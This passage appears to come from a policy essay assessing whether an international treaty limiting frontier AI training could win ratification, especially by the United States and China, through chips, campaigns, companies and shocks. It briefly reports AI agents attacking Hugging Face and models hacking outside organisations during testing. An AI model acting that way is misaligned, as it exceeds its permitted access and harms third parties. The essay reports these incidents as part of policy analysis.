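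It is unclear who would pay. The obvious candidates are the United States and its AI companies, which have the chips and the models. Donors to the ozone fund were protecting themselves as well as others, but American taxpayers would gain little from a promise by Malawi not to train a frontier model, because Malawi could not train one anyway. The only countries that donors have a strong motive to pay are the few that could soon build frontier models, and most of those are rich.

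Of the states a treaty would need, China is the one an offer might sway, because it wants chips that the United States will not sell it. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an appeal from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists relaxed export restrictions among the "carrots" for a deal. In a similar bargain, the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from economic sanctions. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept to the deal at first but then began to reduce its compliance, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

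China could fear the same from a later American president. The United States could fear that China would keep the chips it had received and resume training. Delivering chips in stages would reduce both risks, but Washington is moving in the opposite direction. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

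Payment is unlikely to attract the United States, which already has the chips and is richer than any donor. It would most want China to promise to stop, and the treaty would contain that promise anyway.

### Chips as a penalty for staying out

Withholding chips as a penalty works better than offering them as a reward. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a handful of factories use them. A country that loses access to these suppliers can't get the best chips elsewhere.

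A chip embargo avoids one weakness of the tipping argument. A general trade ban can hurt its members more than outsiders until much of the world has joined, but a chip embargo needs only the few countries that supply chips. Those countries would lose sales, but most other members would lose nothing.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader penalty. An international body would certify countries that met its safety standards. Certified countries would stop importing goods from uncertified ones if AI had gone into making them, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

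The import ban would be the harder part to enforce, for the same reason as a ban on electronics made with CFCs. A car designed with an uncertified model would look like any other car, so customs officers would have to trust the exporter's paperwork. An AI service sold online under its own name would be easier to block.

A club of chip suppliers already exists, but it was set up for other purposes. In December 2025 the United States and five partners founded Pax Silica to cooperate on technology supply chains. According to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, hoping to depend less on China.

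On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to act together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that technology depends on, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A News reports that they will also set up working groups and that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

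Adding a safety condition to an existing club would be easier than founding a new one. The members already coordinate on keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, and they could in principle refuse it to countries that reject audits. But they joined to secure their supplies, and a rule that also restrained their own developers would change the terms of membership. American companies would have the most to lose from it.

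The club would also be poorly placed to persuade China, whose foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. If the same countries later enforced safety rules, Chinese officials could easily present the rules as containment.

### Exclusion and the two leading powers

A penalty works only if a state still has something to lose. China already cannot buy the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them would add little pressure. Restoring access would be a reward, and it would have all the problems of the Iranian bargain. The existing controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the threat further.

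China can retaliate too. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest chip rules, according to The Straits Times.

Even the suppliers disagree about how far to restrict sales to China. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Congress is adding the MATCH Act, which would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China, to a defence bill. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. They might accept lost sales more readily if a treaty also restrained American companies, but no government has proposed this to them.

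Excluding the United States is barely imaginable. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying it, but all three rely on American military protection. The Dutch company ASML also earns only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. The United States can therefore use chips to pressure other countries, hardly any of which could do the same in return.

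### AI campaigns and their money

The best-known AI campaigns began with open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading companies did. Two months later the heads of several of those companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy to sign because it asked for nothing specific. In October 2025 the institute made a firmer demand, for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people signed it.

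Several organised campaigns now exist. The table uses figures from PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Pro-Human AI Coalition, mostly about themselves. It also draws on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) and *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, by an organiser of PauseAI's separate American group.

| Campaign | Reported size or money | Main demand |
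|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Funding plans that start at €200,000 | A pause, through treaty negotiations |
| PauseAI's American group | Projected budget of $440,000 a year | A pause |
| ControlAI | Not stated | A ban on developing superintelligent AI |
| Team Human | Video creators with over 300 million combined subscribers | A global slowdown through international agreements |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Over 50 organisations on four continents | Five programmes, from policy to product design |
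| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million raised | Election of candidates who favour regulation |

Some of these numbers overstate the campaigns' support, because many people subscribe to several video channels and subscribing doesn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign. Volunteers are much scarcer. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, about 20 people gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would reliably come to an event.

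Total funding may not be the problem. AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 American elections, Curi reports, about 178 times the MacArthur Foundation's three grants to the landmine campaign. But that money went to candidates in one country, and the groups that organise the public have much less. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, considers these groups the most underfunded part of the field, though Gates founded one of them and is partly appealing for money.

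ControlAI comes closest to the landmine campaign's single, simple demand. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (sayerji, 2026), a blog post hostile to the group, quotes a TIME report that ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and advised on an American one. But different AI campaigns ask governments for a ban, a pause, a slowdown or just better regulation, so a minister who wants to do little can choose the mildest demand.

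The campaigns also don't have a partner like the World Health Organization, as the tobacco campaign did, and no UN agency has a frontier AI treaty to promote. The UN Secretary-General did welcome the joint call by more than twenty leaders in September, and a UN scientific panel said that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, shows the limits of what such a partner can achieve. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross support it, and activists say most countries favour work on a treaty. Yet on 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The talks require consensus, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking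 stronger language.

Supporters of a ban could leave that forum and write their own treaty, as the landmine campaigners did. They would probably get one fairly quickly, but without the states that lead in these weapons.

Campaigners have even less influence in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent work on AI safety there has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. A 2016 law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a charity cannot easily press the government to sign a treaty. Xi Jinping has often spoken about keeping AI under human control, and the government may still act. If it does, Chinese scientists and officials will probably have persuaded it, with little help from a public campaign.

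### What the companies want

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. OpenAI's executives have also asked for federal safety rules. In November Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other companies joined a handful of governments in a non-binding call from Paris. BetaKit reports that they promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed.

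This support could be sincere even if no company slows down alone. A company that stops by itself loses customers to its rivals, while a treaty would stop the rivals too. The leading companies might even profit from a limit near today's level, because it would keep newcomers from catching up.

But the companies have a very large stake in continuing. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing share offerings that could be among the largest ever, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI and has spent money on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the donation was personal. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders gave the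 group another $50 million.

AI executives have also given over $220 million to President Trump's political fund and other projects, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, reported in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). After meeting them in September, Trump said the industry should police itself. The donations do not prove that the executives asked for this, but Trump had little reason to think they wanted a treaty.

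American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when it cost them almost nothing. AI companies could back a treaty on audits or incident reports for the same reason, since they have already voluntarily promised much of this. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run would prevent them from building successors to the models they sell, and none of them has publicly supported such a limit.

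AI companies' employees may be a more useful constituency. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligent AI, so each is hard to replace. Small groups with a lot at stake also organise well. Some employees have resigned in protest, including a Google engineer who had worked on AI chips, according to thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Resignations get attention but leave fewer critics inside the company.

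### Voters and workers

Nearly eight in ten Americans favour slowing or stopping AI development, according to a poll that thezvi cites. In another poll, by the pollster David Shor, 64 per cent thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters reminded them of the risk from China.

AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about the same as crime. That is probably too low for a president to spend scarce Senate time on a treaty. The published questions were also about slowing AI in general. A voter who wants slower AI might still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require.

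Workers have a clearer interest, and some labor organizations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. But a limit on new training runs would leave employers free to use the models they already have. Unions can protect jobs more directly through contracts and national laws on how employers use AI, so they will probably use most of their influence there.

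### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier company to protect and would share the harm if an AI system escaped control. Twenty of them, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, joined the European Union in September's call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

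But some of these countries intend to catch up. On 3 December President Macron told a conference in Paris that Europe could win the AI race and wanted to, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The Dutch prime minister announced the European projects with him, and the Finnish president, who had helped initiate the September call, attended. France, the Netherlands and Finland had backed the Paris safety call weeks earlier.

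These positions are compatible if the treaty requires audits, because European companies could pass them too. A fixed ceiling would be harder for Europeans to accept because it would preserve the American and Chinese lead. They would probably ask for access to the best existing models in return.

### What being first would win

An early member of an AI treaty could vote on questions the negotiators had left open, such as where to set the compute threshold or who may carry out audits. It could also bid to host the new institution. Three governments wanted to host the high seas treaty's secretariat, and an AI body would be more valuable to host. If members shared chips or models, negotiators could also reserve the first deliveries for states that joined by a certain date, which might make states race to join.

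However, the race to join early could split. China backs the World AI Cooperation Organization, which already has a host city, Shanghai. A government that wants to be an early member can join that organization instead, without accepting any limit on training.

The United States and China would gain little from ratifying an AI treaty first. A treaty that depends on their membership has to give them a vote whenever they join, and each would rather see the other commit first. A clause that binds neither until both have ratified would make it safe to ratify first, but it would give neither a reason to hurry.

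They could instead set a date together, as they did for the Paris Agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. That is far too soon for a treaty on training, but it could be a deadline for getting their incident channel working.

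### What the 2026 intrusions changed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during testing. The September declaration mentioned such cases, so they clearly influenced what governments said.

In the United States, they also seem to have influenced what the government did. Six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement with Trump to work with independent auditors and keep their AI tools from hacking. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered a report on AI risks and told one of its officials to set up incident reporting.

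Binding international rules have not followed. VOA reports that the incident channel between the United States and China was still not operating by mid-November, and that the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

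Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but they have adopted none in the nearly five months since the Hugging Face attack. The attack was a much milder shock because it mainly harmed a company, whereas Chernobyl spread fallout over farmland. After the attack, governments also lacked guidelines that officials could quickly turn into a treaty.

Although it would be wrong for campaigners to hope for a worse accident, they can prepare a text. The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders require urgent legal work. A finished draft on incident reporting would be the closest equivalent of the nuclear guidelines.

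Even a worse accident might not lead to limits on training. An intrusion also shows governments how powerful the technology is and gives them another reason to want it for themselves. In the same months as the safety declarations, the United States tightened its chip controls and Europe announced plans to catch up.

### Whether speed would reach the necessary states

The table gives a verdict on each condition, first for most countries and then for the United States and China.

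| Condition | Most countries | United States and China | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Buildable | Buildable for China, missing for the United States | A donor commits money, or Washington offers chips in return for limits |
| Exclusion | Buildable | Missing | Supplier countries tie chip sales to safety rules that also bind their own companies |
| Coalitions | Buildable, since they lack an international partner | Present in the United States, missing in China | A UN agency adopts a draft treaty, or Beijing lets independent groups raise money |
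| Constituencies | Present for audits, buildable for a ceiling | Buildable for audits in the United States, missing for a ban | Leading companies lobby for a specific treaty, or American voters rank AI among their top few issues |
| Competition | Buildable | Missing | Washington and Beijing announce a joint date for ratifying |
| Shock | Present for incident reporting | Present for incident reporting, missing for limits | Governments respond to another incident with a binding duty |

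The entry for American constituencies is the least certain because opinion moved quickly in 2026 and the companies have not yet had to choose between a real treaty and their growth plans.

The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for most of the world. The fourth is much weaker, because the conditions are hardest to create in the two countries that matter most. Its defenders need to explain how ratification by other countries would lead those two to join.

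Market access is the most promising condition to reproduce. The European Union and other large markets could agree to admit only models that had passed an audit, just as importers of modified seeds set terms for foreign companies under the Cartagena Protocol. American companies would then have to accept audits to sell there, and might ask their government to join the agreement so that they could help write the rules.

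But an import rule applies only to what a company sells. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any sale. A company could also train a dangerous model and keep it for its own research, or sell it only at home. Import rules might therefore spread audits of finished products fairly well, but they would do little to limit training.

Embarrassment might also push governments to ratify, but the talks on autonomous weapons suggest its effect is weak. Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules for years while most other countries wanted them. A government that believes its security depends on a technology can evidently tolerate being in the minority.

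The conditions would be far more useful if the United States and China agreed first, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did on nuclear tests in 1963. The United States could then support a chip embargo against states that stayed out, and China would have less reason to call it containment. Both countries could help pay for shared models. Other governments would have seats and votes to compete for, and could quickly provide the ratifications needed within the next couple of years.

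None of this gives the two governments a reason to make the agreement. Each would have to believe that racing was too dangerous and that it could tell whether the other had stopped. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. If a joint trial at one American and one Chinese data centre confirmed this, it would probably do more to support the fourth premise than another fifty signatures from countries without a frontier developer.
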